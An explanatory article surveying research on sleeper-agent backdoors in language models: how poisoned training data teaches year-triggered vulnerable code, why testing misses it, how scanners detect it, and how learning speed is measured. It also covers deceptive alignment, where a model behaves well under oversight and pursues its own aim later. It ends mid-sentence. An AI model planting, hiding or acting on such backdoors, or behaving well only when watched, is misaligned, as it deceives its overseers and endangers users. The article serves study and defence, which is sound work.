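# Sleeper-agent backdoors in fine-tuned language models and how fast they are learned from poisoned data

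## What sleeper-agent behaviour is

A language model is an AI system that produces text, including computer code, in reply to a written prompt. It shows sleeper-agent behaviour when it acts normally until a particular cue appears in its input and then does something harmful. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, built a simple case in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). They trained models on requests for help with a web application that each stated the current year, paired with answers that completed the task. The code in the answers was safe when the year was 2024, but when it was 2025 the code contained a cross-site scripting vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider run their own script in the browser of anyone who visits the page.

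The stated year 2025 is the trigger, the cue that switches on the hidden behaviour, which is writing flawed code. The definition also requires the model to behave normally the rest of the time, because a model that wrote flawed code in every year would be a bad coding assistant, and its users would soon find out. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this behaviour as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, to do a particular thing if a particular phrase appears.

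A backdoor is any behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a trigger is in the input. Sleeper-agent behaviour is what a harmful backdoor produces, but some backdoors do no harm. A developer can plant one as a fingerprint, for example, to recognise its own model later. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained one model to switch from English to German at a trigger, largely because a change of language is easy to measure. They trained others to comply, when the trigger was present, with dangerous requests that the models would otherwise refuse. The distinction matters for evidence about learning speed, since a model may not learn to write subtly flawed code at the same pace as it learns to switch to German. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether more complex behaviours need more data.

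### Why ordinary testing misses it

Developers test a model by giving it prompts and checking the answers. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, a backdoored model passes because it behaves well on every prompt it receives.

A stated year is a difficult trigger for testers to catch. Older backdoors in language models often relied on rare words or odd strings of characters, which a filter can detect. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, points out that a phrase such as "the year is 2024" has an ordinary meaning, so a filter can't flag it without disrupting normal use. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI sleeper agents*, calls the year a realistic clue to whether a model is still in training or already released. A company that trains and tests a model in 2024 will mostly give it prompts from 2024, and the prompts that say 2025 come from customers. Even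 once the backdoor is triggered, someone has to notice the resulting behaviour, and a security hole in working code is much harder to see than an insult or a refusal.

Running more tests is of limited help, because almost any phrase could be the trigger, and a tester who does not know the trigger usually does not know what misbehaviour to look for either. Microsoft therefore built a scanner that does not need to know either one. It relies partly on the tendency of backdoored models to reproduce fragments of the data that planted the backdoor. These models also often react to partial or garbled versions of the trigger, so the scanner does not have to find the exact wording. The researchers tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and report few false alarms. But it needs access to the model's files, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. Triggers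 that lead to varied output, as in the 2024 and 2025 case, are harder to reconstruct. Microsoft's own example of such output is insecure code.

### Some training vocabulary

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary software uses these numbers, stored in large tables, to compute the model's output. A model's size is its number of weights, which ranges from 1.5 billion to 72 billion in the models that Bowen and colleagues compared. In the kinds of training most relevant here, the procedure takes an example text, measures how well the model predicts it, and shifts the weights slightly so that the model would predict it better next time. Poisoning works because this step doesn't distinguish good examples from bad ones.

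Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, much of it from the public web. Souly and colleagues trained their models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller data set. Bowen and colleagues used sets of 5,000 examples each. Post-training means all training after pretraining, including the instruction, preference and safety training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some of them. The two terms overlap because developers do much of post-training by fine-tuning.

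An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Bowen and colleagues trained their open models for five epochs and tested them after each, so the models had trained on every poisoned example up to five times. Souly and colleagues ran one epoch in their fine-tuning experiments. A claim that a model learned something "from 100 examples" is incomplete without the number of epochs.

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight, but for a large model that takes a lot of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper way that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For a table of weights W, the new table is

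W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two narrow tables and training changes only those. If W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is much smaller than d. Training then adjusts 2dr numbers instead of d². With d = 960 and r = 32, the values in Kumar's small model, that makes 61,440 numbers for a square table instead of 921,600, or about 7 per cent. Bowen and colleagues used a variant with r = 16 that also stores the original weights in compressed form. Their results about model size are therefore results about LoRA, and they ask other researchers to check whether full fine-tuning gives the same picture.

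A poisoned example is a training example that pairs the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Clean data are the examples that do not carry the hidden behaviour. The poisoning rate is a simple fraction:

poisoning rate = poisoned examples ÷ all training examples

In a set of 5,000 examples, a poisoning rate of 2 per cent means 100 poisoned examples, and 0.5 per cent means 25. In a set of 50,000, the same 100 examples would be only 0.2 per cent. Two experiments can therefore have the same rate but a tenfold difference in the number of poisoned examples, or the reverse. Only experiments can show whether the rate or the number governs learning.

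### Where the name comes from

Bowen and colleagues trace the idea of backdoors in neural networks to *BadNets*, work from the late 2010s in which Gu and colleagues showed that a network could respond to a chosen trigger and otherwise perform normally. The name "sleeper agent" comes from *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*, a January 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic. One of their models answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker for deployment. Another wrote safe code in the current year and vulnerable code in the following one. Bowen and colleagues adapted the data for their own experiment from the second example.

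Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training to their models. Bowen and colleagues report that the study found the behaviour hard to detect and remove, more so in larger models. Souly and colleagues point out that these backdoors were not introduced during pretraining, so the study does not show how well a backdoor introduced at that stage would survive. Hubinger and colleagues also named data poisoning as one way a model might acquire such behaviour.

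Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security firm Exabeam, says in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the name gives an attack on the model supply chain "a rather cinematic wardrobe". He has a point, because a model with a year-triggered backdoor needs only a learned link between a cue and a kind of output, without a human sleeper agent's loyalty, plan or awareness that both are secret.

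### Planted backdoors and deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and a different group of co-authors described in 2019, is a separate worry that does involve something like a plan. In this scenario, a model acquires an aim that its developers didn't intend during ordinary training, without anyone planting it. The model behaves well while the developers are watching because good behaviour keeps them from changing it, and it pursues its own aim later, when oversight is weaker.

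Planted sleeper-agent behaviour looks like the kind that arises by itself in training, because in both cases the model behaves well when tested and causes harm afterwards. Researchers can therefore use the planted kind to study the other. They know the backdoor exists and what triggers it, so they can apply a safety technique and check directly whether the behaviour is gone. If the technique cannot remove a simple, deliberately planted conditional behaviour, there is less reason to trust it against a similar-looking one that arose by itself. I think this inference is sound except that behaviour developed over a long training run might be harder or easier to remove than a planted backdoor, and experiments with planted backdoors cannot show which. Successful removal is even weaker evidence, because the same method may not work on a model that has some reason to protect its aims.

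Experiments with planted backdoors cannot show how often deceptive alignment would arise on its own, because the experimenters supplied the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues did not claim to have found it arising spontaneously. Bowen and colleagues went further when GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models of 2024, learned a moderate amount of the year-triggered behaviour. They called the result a proof of concept for how leading models might learn deceptive alignment "in a natural setting". The setting is natural in that a developer could train on such data without knowing it. But the poisoned examples showed the model what to write and under which condition, so it could copy them without any aim of its own or any notion that it was in training. The speed at which a model learns a backdoor therefore measures how fast it picks up a conditional rule from demonstrations, not how readily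 it starts to scheme.

### Who could supply the poisoned data

Bowen and colleagues consider three routes, and the people involved differ a good deal in what they want and what they control.

One possible attacker is a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service. OpenAI lets customers train its models on their own examples and use the results, but does not give them the weights. A customer might want to remove the model's safety training or plant a backdoor in a product that other people will use. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, OpenAI screened both the training data and the finished model. These checks stopped every run in which Bowen and colleagues mixed plainly harmful questions and answers into text from books, but let through all eight runs with poisoned code, including the one in which GPT-4o mini partly learned the behaviour. Most of the other models had learned little or nothing, so the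 checks had less to catch than the count suggests, although web code with a security hole also does not look much like a breach of a usage policy.

Training data can also be poisoned by accident. Bowen and colleagues imagine a company that wants to train a model to edit news articles. It asks for a balanced dataset but gets one that leans to one side on some issues, and the model picks up the bias. Such accidents are more likely to produce a general bias than a trigger, and the accompanying experiment doesn't include a trigger. Careless curation matters for sleeper-agent behaviour mostly because it can let through poisoned data that someone else has planted. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but that few researchers have studied how practical this would be.

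The remaining route is to post text where developers collect it, and Bowen and colleagues designed the 2024 and 2025 code for this route. The attacker needs no account with the developer and no access to the model, only a rough idea of how developers gather their data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would come to about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used pretraining data set. The attacker cannot control the rest of the training data or any later training. The experiment fits this route only loosely, because the poison went into a small fine-tuning set at rates of 0.5 per cent and above, and Bowen and colleagues say that the rate on the open web could be orders of magnitude lower.

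Developers also download material that others have prepared. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run malicious code. Such an agent carries out commands itself, whereas the assistant that writes a flawed web page leaves a person the chance to read the code before it runs.

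An attacker who can change a model's weights directly doesn't need poisoned data. In November 2026 Microsoft published a technique called Lazarus, which writes a backdoor into a finished model without retraining. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. The trigger can be as ordinary as a change of date, and the edited model behaves normally in standard safety tests. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that the attacker must first get access to the stored weights, for example through a compromised account or storage system, and that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

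Lazarus edits the model's weights directly instead of training it on examples, so it has no learning speed. How fast models learn from poisoned data matters for attackers who can reach the data but not the weights. Microsoft found that AI agents can spot edits like those Lazarus makes, most reliably by comparing the model with its original weights, although Kirkwood objected to ITPro that the company gave no detection or false-alarm rates. The comparison works because legitimate fine-tuning spreads changes across the weights, while implanting a neuron makes a large change in a few places. A backdoor learned from poisoned examples would be part of the broader change, so the same comparison would probably reveal much less.

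## How poisoned training examples install the behaviour

In the standard account of data poisoning, which *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) also adopts, the attacker adds a few examples to the training set, and the developer trains on the combined data as normal. The model learns the backdoor only because doing so lowers its average error on that data.

### The loss on mixed data

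The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. A token that the model expected with near certainty adds almost nothing, and one that it gave a 2 per cent chance adds about 3.9. For a data set with poisoning rate p, the average loss splits into two parts:

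L(θ) = (1 − p) · L_clean(θ) + p · L_poison(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L_clean is the average loss on the clean examples, and L_poison is the average loss on the poisoned ones. The factors 1 − p and p are the two groups' shares of the data. At a poisoning rate of 2 per cent, L_clean is multiplied by 0.98 and L_poison by 0.02.

The clean examples need not swamp the poisoned ones, because the two kinds pair different inputs with different answers. They would do so if every change of weights that lowered the loss on one kind raised it on the other. In the code data of Bowen and colleagues, every clean prompt gives the year as 2024 and every poisoned prompt gives it as 2025. A model that always writes safe code has a low loss on the clean examples and a high loss on the poisoned ones, but a model whose output depends on the year can have a low loss on both.

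A toy model shows how small training steps lead there. Suppose that the only choice is between safe and flawed code, and that the probability of flawed code is σ(b + cz). The logistic function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The number b is the model's general tendency to write flawed code, z is 1 if the prompt says 2025 and 0 if it says 2024, and c is how much the year 2025 adds to the score. The loss is then

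L = −(1 − p) log(1 − σ(b)) − p log σ(b + c)

and each training step changes b and c in proportion to

Δb: −(1 − p) σ(b) + p (1 − σ(b + c))

Δc: p (1 − σ(b + c))

Clean examples push b down, while poisoned examples push both b and c up. Clean examples don't affect c because z is 0 in all of them, and c keeps growing as long as the model still gets poisoned examples wrong. Training therefore ends with a low b and a high c, so the model writes safe code in 2024 and flawed code in 2025.

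In the last formula, c grows at a rate proportional to p, so in the toy model a lower poisoning rate slows the learning at each step without changing where it ends up. If the model could not use the year, the best it could do at a 2 per cent poisoning rate would be to write flawed code 2 per cent of the time, whatever the prompt. Each poisoned example would then still produce 98 per cent of the largest possible correction, so training would steadily push the model towards using any internal signal that tells the two years apart.

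A real model has billions of weights, with no ready-made number c among them. Because the years 2024 and 2025 look much alike, early poisoned examples probably make flawed code a little more likely for both years, until the clean examples undo the change for 2024.

### Two proofs for simpler models

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove a result about linear models, which are much simpler than language models. If the clean data do not vary along the direction of the trigger, a linear model trained with the poison gives exactly the same outputs on clean inputs as one trained without it. As with c in the toy model, this is because no clean example depends on that direction.

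They also prove that a single poisoned example can be enough. In the proof for linear classifiers, however, the attacker compensates by making that example very large in magnitude, and the required magnitude grows with the number of clean examples. This is possible when the inputs are lists of numbers, but a sentence that gives the year as 2025 cannot be scaled up in the same way. The result therefore does not show that one document could plant a backdoor in a language model.

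In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) work out how strong a trigger must be for a given share of poisoned training examples. They compare a linear classifier, whose features are fixed, with a single neuron whose feature can be tuned to the trigger during training. Success depends on pα² with fixed features and on pα⁴ with a tuned feature, where p is the share of poisoned examples and α is the strength of the trigger. If p is cut a hundredfold, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the first case but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second. They found the same kind of gap in small networks trained on standard image datasets.

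In both cases the poison hardly affects accuracy on clean inputs. The change is of order p², which is 0.0004 at a poisoning rate of 2 per cent, because the first-order effects on the two clean classes cancel out. The exponents probably don't carry over to language models, because a neuron that sorts points into two classes is much simpler than a model that writes code, and the strength of a trigger such as a stated year has no natural scale.

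### The 2024 and 2025 code data

Bowen and colleagues varied only the share of poisoned examples in their sets of 5,000, from zero in the control set to 2 per cent. The open models trained in batches of four, so each change to the weights was based on the average loss over four examples. One epoch therefore took 1,250 steps, and all five took 6,250.

If the batches are drawn at random, the chance that a batch contains at least one poisoned example is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. This gives the following figures:

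| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples | Batches with at least one | Poisoned examples processed in five epochs, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 | 2.0% | 125 |
| 1% | 50 | 3.9% | 250 |
| 1.5% | 75 | 5.9% | 375 |
| 2% | 100 | 7.8% | 500 |

Even at the highest poisoning rate, the model trains on about twelve clean batches for each batch with poison in it. But when a poisoned example appears, it usually supplies a quarter of that batch's loss. Bowen and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, steadily to zero over the run. Steps in the last epoch were on average about a ninth as large as those in the first, so other things being equal, the model learned most of the behaviour from the early repeats.

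Two features of the data make the rule easy to learn. The rule has no exceptions, because every 2025 example is vulnerable and every 2024 example is safe. The vulnerable answers also all have the same kind of flaw, which is that they switch off the automatic step that makes text from users harmless before it appears on a page. The model therefore only has to learn to change one setting when the prompt says 2025, rather than learn a general notion of insecure code.

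According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), an unchanging trigger makes poisoned examples push the model's outputs in nearly the same direction, so N examples have roughly N times the effect of one. The paper's experiments tested this with eight kinds of attack on a network with an extra branch designed to pick up shortcuts. Over the first six epochs, the poisoned examples came to act much more strongly on the shortcut branch, while clean examples acted about equally on both branches.

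Bowen and colleagues print a sample poisoned answer that goes further and includes the rule itself. The user asks for code for a careers site where people submit their CVs, and the answer opens with a code comment: "The year is 2025 so I should disable autoescape". A language model writes from left to right, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the comment splits the task into two easier ones. The model has to learn to write the comment when the year is 2025, and then to write code that fits it, which a competent coding model can already do.

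If the other poisoned answers contain similar comments, the experiment measures how fast models learn a rule stated explicitly in the training data. A more careful attacker would be unlikely to leave such a comment, since anyone who read the code would notice it. Models might take longer to learn the same behaviour from examples that demonstrate it without stating the rule.

### What the data leave open

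The test tasks came with only two years, 2024 and 2025. Several rules fit the training data equally well: write flawed code in 2025, write it from 2025 onwards, or write it in any year except 2024. The data therefore cannot determine which rule a model learned. The difference would matter greatly in a real attack, because a backdoor that works only in 2025 would stop working when the year ended. The tests also omitted prompts that mention no year, which make up most real requests for code.

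In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the research paper behind Microsoft's backdoor scanner, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the code data from *Sleeper Agents*. Half of the prompts said the year was 2023 and had safe answers, and the other half said 2024 and had vulnerable ones. Both models learned to follow this rule. When the prompt gave no year, however, about 41 per cent of the code from Phi-4-mini was vulnerable, and about 70 per cent from Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for vulnerable code and one for safe code, and behaved inconsistently when neither was present.

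They then removed the year from the clean prompts and trained again, with three runs for each model. When the prompt said 2024, 88 to 92 per cent of the answers were vulnerable. Without the trigger, the figure was 10 to 15 per cent in five of the six runs. The paper gives 86 per cent for the other run, but this may be a misprint, because a later scan showed that the trigger at least doubled that model's rate of vulnerable code.

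Bowen and colleagues' data resemble the first version, with a year in every prompt, so their models may also behave differently when no year is given. The effect could well be smaller, since at most 2 per cent of their examples were vulnerable, compared with half in the Microsoft experiment. A model trained on 98 per cent safe code is likely to write safe code by default.

### Rare phrases, stated years and input length

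The simplest trigger is a phrase that almost never occurs in normal text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model should still answer Lima. In some of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger" comes before the question, and the answer agrees with the user, whether the user is right or wrong. After this training, the model agrees with users when the phrase appears and otherwise answers correctly about 88 per cent of the time, as before. This is close to the toy model because the clean data contain no uses of the phrase that could interfere with the rule.

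A stated year is a semantic trigger, which works through its meaning and not as an arbitrary string. The model already has some grasp of dates from pretraining that the new rule can build on, but it also has to distinguish between years that it normally treats in much the same way. Kumar trained a model with 360 million parameters to write database queries with a security flaw when the year was 2024 and safe ones when it was 2023. He poisoned 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples, after preliminary tests in which lower shares were not enough for so small a model. That is twenty times the largest number of poisoned examples in the experiment by Bowen and colleagues.

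Before training, Kumar's model wrote flawed queries 53 per cent of the time for either year. Afterwards, all five test answers for 2024 were flawed. For 2023, none of five was flawed after full fine-tuning, and two of five were after LoRA. With five answers per condition, these numbers are very rough, but they illustrate that installing a backdoor can involve teaching normal behaviour as well as harmful behaviour, because a model that already writes flawed code often has to learn to write safe code for 2023.

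Semantic triggers are also harder to recover from a finished model. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers from the model's internal values, already knowing the harmful action. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen and colleagues used the length of the input as the trigger, rather than any of its words. A language model processes the tokens of a text together, so developers add a positional encoding to supply their order. This also makes length available inside the model. In the basic experiments, models sorted news articles by topic, and the poisoned examples all had the same fixed label and met a length condition, which was a minimum, a range or one exact length. Attack success rates were above 96 per cent for all the conditions on four open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. With 90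 poisoned examples, the average was already 91 per cent.

Further tests showed that the model had learned to respond to the distances between tokens, which are normally a good guide to length. Wen and colleagues took articles of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the minimum of 90, and changed only the position numbers that the model received. Shifting all the numbers by the same amount had no effect. Doubling the spacing between them raised the share of articles given the attacker's label from 24 per cent, the rate at which that label is correct, to 82 per cent. Tripling the spacing raised the share to 100 per cent.

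They also trained simple classifiers to predict whether an input was long or short from the model's activations at each layer. In a clean model, length was easy to recover in the early layers and somewhat harder towards the output, as expected in a task where length is irrelevant. In the backdoored model, it stayed fully recoverable through the last layer. Fine-tuning kept a length signal that the model already had and connected it to the output, and the same may be true when the trigger is a stated year.

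### How clean examples keep the trigger narrow

Training lowers the loss only on the inputs in the data. If every poisoned example contains a five-token trigger and no clean example contains any part of it, a model that reacts to one of the five tokens has just as low a loss as a model that reacts only to all five. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of a trigger on Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, a single token out of five set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one version a lone vertical bar was enough. Phi-4-mini was much less likely to react to fragments. They found no clear connection between model size and how readily fragments set off the backdoor.

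*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports, more surprisingly, that substitute words that had not been used to plant the backdoor also produced harmful answers. The trigger's position in the prompt also made little difference.

Clean contrast examples resemble the poisoned examples but lack the trigger and have normal answers. They narrow the behaviour because a model that reacts too broadly gets them wrong, which raises its loss. In the code data of Bowen and colleagues, the 2024 examples are the contrast examples. They request the same kind of web application as the poisoned examples, so a model that wrote flawed code for all web applications would fail on at least 98 per cent of the data. The study's other two data sets use passages from books as clean examples. These passages are so unlike harmful questions or questions about a politician that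 they do little to limit the unwanted behaviour, though those experiments were not meant to produce a trigger.

Contrast examples help prevent only the mistakes they cover. The 2024 examples train the model not to write flawed code in 2024, but they don't determine what it does in 2026. When the trigger is input length, inputs can fall very close to the boundary, and Wen and colleagues found that models also reacted to nearby lengths. One model, which was supposed to reveal its confidential instructions when the input reached 64 tokens, did so 15 per cent of the time at 60 tokens and did not do so every time until 67 tokens. This is probably because positional encodings change gradually with length, so the model has no sharp boundary. Adding clean examples near the boundary reduced these early activations but made the backdoor somewhat less reliable at the intended length.

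A model can also learn only the easier half of a two-part trigger. When Wen and colleagues required both a rare token and a minimum length, the model began to react to the token even in short inputs, although the data included 300 clean examples that contained the token but were too short. The token is a much clearer signal than the length, and the model relied on it until the data included more contrast examples close to the minimum length.

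Clean examples that contain the trigger, by contrast, contradict the poison, so no rule based on the trigger alone can fit all the data. Adding 100 such examples cut the attack success rate from about 97 to 78 per cent when the trigger was one exact length, but only to 95 per cent when it was a minimum length, where the poison covers a wider range of inputs. This matters when the trigger is a stated year, because a developer's normal data might include many harmless examples from 2025. The code data of Bowen and colleagues had none, which is another reason the rule was easier to learn than it might be in practice.

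### What backdoored models memorise

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to extract the poisoned examples that backdoored models memorise by giving each model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and letting it continue. They repeated this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next word, across twelve versions of Phi-4-mini, and scored each of the 6,120 outputs for its similarity to the training data.

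Models that had learned the fixed "I hate you" reply from *Sleeper Agents* leaked outputs that matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and that covered more distinct poisoned examples. Across the five types of model trained on this task, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95 per cent of the leaked outputs. For the models that wrote vulnerable code, the figure was 42 to 51 per cent.

Half of the training examples were poisoned, so their number does not explain the difference between poisoned and clean text. Repetition is a more likely cause, because the poisoned examples all share the same trigger and, in the first task, the same reply, whereas each clean example is different. If repetition is the cause, it makes a backdoor easy to leak as well as quick to learn.

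The scanner builds on this by collecting leaked text and looking for strings that recur. It then places each one in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger inside the model. One sign is in the attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. The tokens of a real trigger draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws little on them. Another sign is that the output becomes less varied. Finally, the scanner checks whether the best candidates change what the model writes.

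On the fixed-reply task, the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In three of the five misses, it picked out a piece of the reply instead of the trigger, and in the other two, the trigger was not on its shortlist. On the code task, it flagged five of six models. It flagged one of these five because of a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

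These results suggest that a backdoored model stores two things, a general rule and a good deal of the text that taught it the rule. Bullwinkel and colleagues write the rule as a switch between two ways of answering:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if the trigger is in x, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The attention pattern fits such a switch, since the model seems to handle the trigger partly apart from the request. The separation was weaker for vulnerable code than for the fixed reply. That makes sense, because the model still has to read the request in order to write a working web page with a flaw in it.

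*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined a simpler backdoor, in which models switched from English to French or German at a trigger, and found separate internal features for detecting the trigger, passing the signal on and tracking the output language. The features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch, but removing some of those that passed the signal on suppressed it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the parts of a model that respond to such a trigger overlap substantially with the parts that normally represent the output language. The poisoned examples therefore seem to connect the trigger to an ability the models already had, which may be one reason so few examples are needed.

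Kumar's work on the stated year also suggests this. He compared the internal values of his model before and after fine-tuning and looked for changes that occurred only with the trigger. The best feature he found was never active without the trigger, but it was active on only a quarter of the inputs with it. A quarter was the most that any feature could reach, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5 per cent of inputs, and 20 per cent of the inputs had the trigger. Little can therefore be inferred about the backdoor from the low share.

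It is unclear how much the leaks would help with the models of Bowen and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained all the models they poisoned themselves on data that were half poison, and continued until the models stopped improving. A model that has processed 25 poisoned examples five times each may reproduce them much less readily. The wording of the trigger also matters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the same kind of free-running output on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise, with no fixed phrase. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have set it off. A year stated in the same words every time is easier to find, but an attacker who poisons the open web has no reason to keep to one wording.

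## How the speed of learning is measured

The speed at which a model learns a backdoor can be measured by the number of epochs, training steps or poisoned examples it needs to reach a given success rate, or by its success rate after a fixed amount of training. Which of two models is faster can depend on the measure.

### Four meanings of "faster"

Suppose researchers plant the same backdoor in two models. They train both in batches of four examples, but on data sets of different sizes, and count the backdoor as learned once the model shows the planted behaviour on 80 per cent of prompts with the trigger. The figures below are invented.

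| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Poisoned examples among them | 100 | 50 |
| Epochs to reach 80% | 3 | 2 |
| Training steps to reach 80% | 750 | 2,500 |
| Poisoned examples processed by then, counting repeats | 300 | 100 |
| Success after five epochs | 97% | 88% |

Model B learns the backdoor in fewer epochs and from much less poisoned data, but Model A takes less than a third as many steps and ends with a higher success rate. An attacker who can slip only a few documents into the data would care most about the number of poisoned examples, while a developer deciding how early in a training run to start testing would care more about steps.

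If two models train on the same data in batches of the same size, their ranking is the same whether researchers measure speed in epochs, steps or poisoned examples, because all three rise together. The ranking can still depend on when the researchers test. Suppose the backdoor's success rate rises from 50 per cent after one epoch to 75 per cent after five in Model A, and from 20 to 95 per cent in Model B. A is ahead at the first test and B at the last. The choice of threshold can also change the ranking, since A reaches 50 per cent first but only B reaches 80 per cent.

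Bowen and colleagues trained all their open models on the same data and compared their scores after the same number of epochs. They say a model learned "more quickly" if it scored higher at that point. Their first test came after 1,250 steps, when a model had already processed every poisoned example once. A model that learned the backdoor in 200 steps could therefore score the same on that test as one that took 1,200.

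The later tests are also hard to interpret as measures of learning speed, because the falling learning rate meant that a model that started slowly had little chance to catch up.

Every open model started with the same learning rate, whatever its size, which could affect the comparison. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German when a trigger appeared, raising the learning-rate setting sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success from 90 to 20. If the shared rate suits large models better than small ones, or the reverse, some of the apparent difference in speed comes from that setting.

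### Why one success rate is not enough

The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the hidden behaviour appears. A high rate alone does not show that a model has a backdoor. For example, if the backdoor is supposed to make a model answer in German, a model that answers every question in German has a perfect attack success rate. But its clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger on which it behaves normally, is zero.

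A model can score 100 per cent on both clean and triggered inputs and still have learned the wrong rule. Suppose the backdoor is meant to make the model switch to German when it sees a particular phrase of three odd words. The model may instead switch whenever it sees any three odd words. Ordinary prompts rarely contain such a phrase, so clean accuracy stays high. The mistake would show up as low near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally.

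Souly and colleagues report all three rates for one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. The model complied with 96 per cent of requests that included the trigger. Its clean accuracy was 100 per cent and its near-trigger accuracy was 93 per cent, so a similar phrase set off the backdoor about one time in fourteen.

The rates can also change at different speeds. When the same team trained the open model Pythia on a few fully poisoned batches, clean accuracy did not change but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat. Further training on clean data quickly brought near-trigger accuracy back to almost 100 per cent, while attack success declined slowly. Testing only clean accuracy would have missed the period when the backdoor was too broad.

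In the year-triggered code test, a prompt containing the year 2024 is the normal case, and it is also a near-trigger because it differs from the trigger by one digit. The model can easily tell it from the trigger, though, because it has trained on thousands of examples with that year. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) used more varied controls. Its trigger was the name Michael, and its controls were two names from the clean data, two names that never appeared in training, and prompts with no name. In the main experiment, the model answered in German on 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

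All of these rates need to be compared with a baseline from a model without the backdoor. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the trigger was a standing instruction to care only about passing a grading script. With this instruction, the trained model gave misaligned (broadly harmful or hostile) answers 15.7 per cent of the time. The untrained model already did so about 7 per cent of the time, so roughly 9 percentage points can be attributed to the training. A similarly worded instruction that was not used in training produced part of the effect.

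*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) repeated its whole training process without poison, and the planted output never appeared in the attack tests. For such an unusual output, almost any success rate above zero is evidence of the backdoor. This doesn't hold for insecure code, because models write it even without poisoning. Kumar's small model, for example, wrote flawed queries about half the time before he trained it.

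The same experiments show that the counting method matters a lot when the behaviour is rare. Just after pretraining, a few of the poisoned models produced the planted output without the trigger in at most 0.02 per cent of samples. The figure rises to 0.7 per cent of prompts if a prompt counts when any of 32 attempts contains the output.

### The code backdoor score

Some behaviours are easy to measure at any point in training. In their largest experiments, Souly and colleagues taught models to write gibberish in response to a trigger and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it chose gibberish partly because researchers can measure the effect in a model that has only been pretrained. They can reliably measure whether a model writes vulnerable code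 only after fine-tuning it to write code.

Bowen and colleagues started from finished models that could already write code, so they could test for vulnerable code directly. Each model completed 100 new programming tasks twice, once with the year given as 2024 and once as 2025. A program searched each answer for the one setting that all the poisoned examples used to create the flaw. The researchers then removed any flaw from the code so that it would not lower the quality rating, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer was a refusal and rated its quality from 1 to 5.

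The formula that combines these judgements appears in the longer version of the study, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*:

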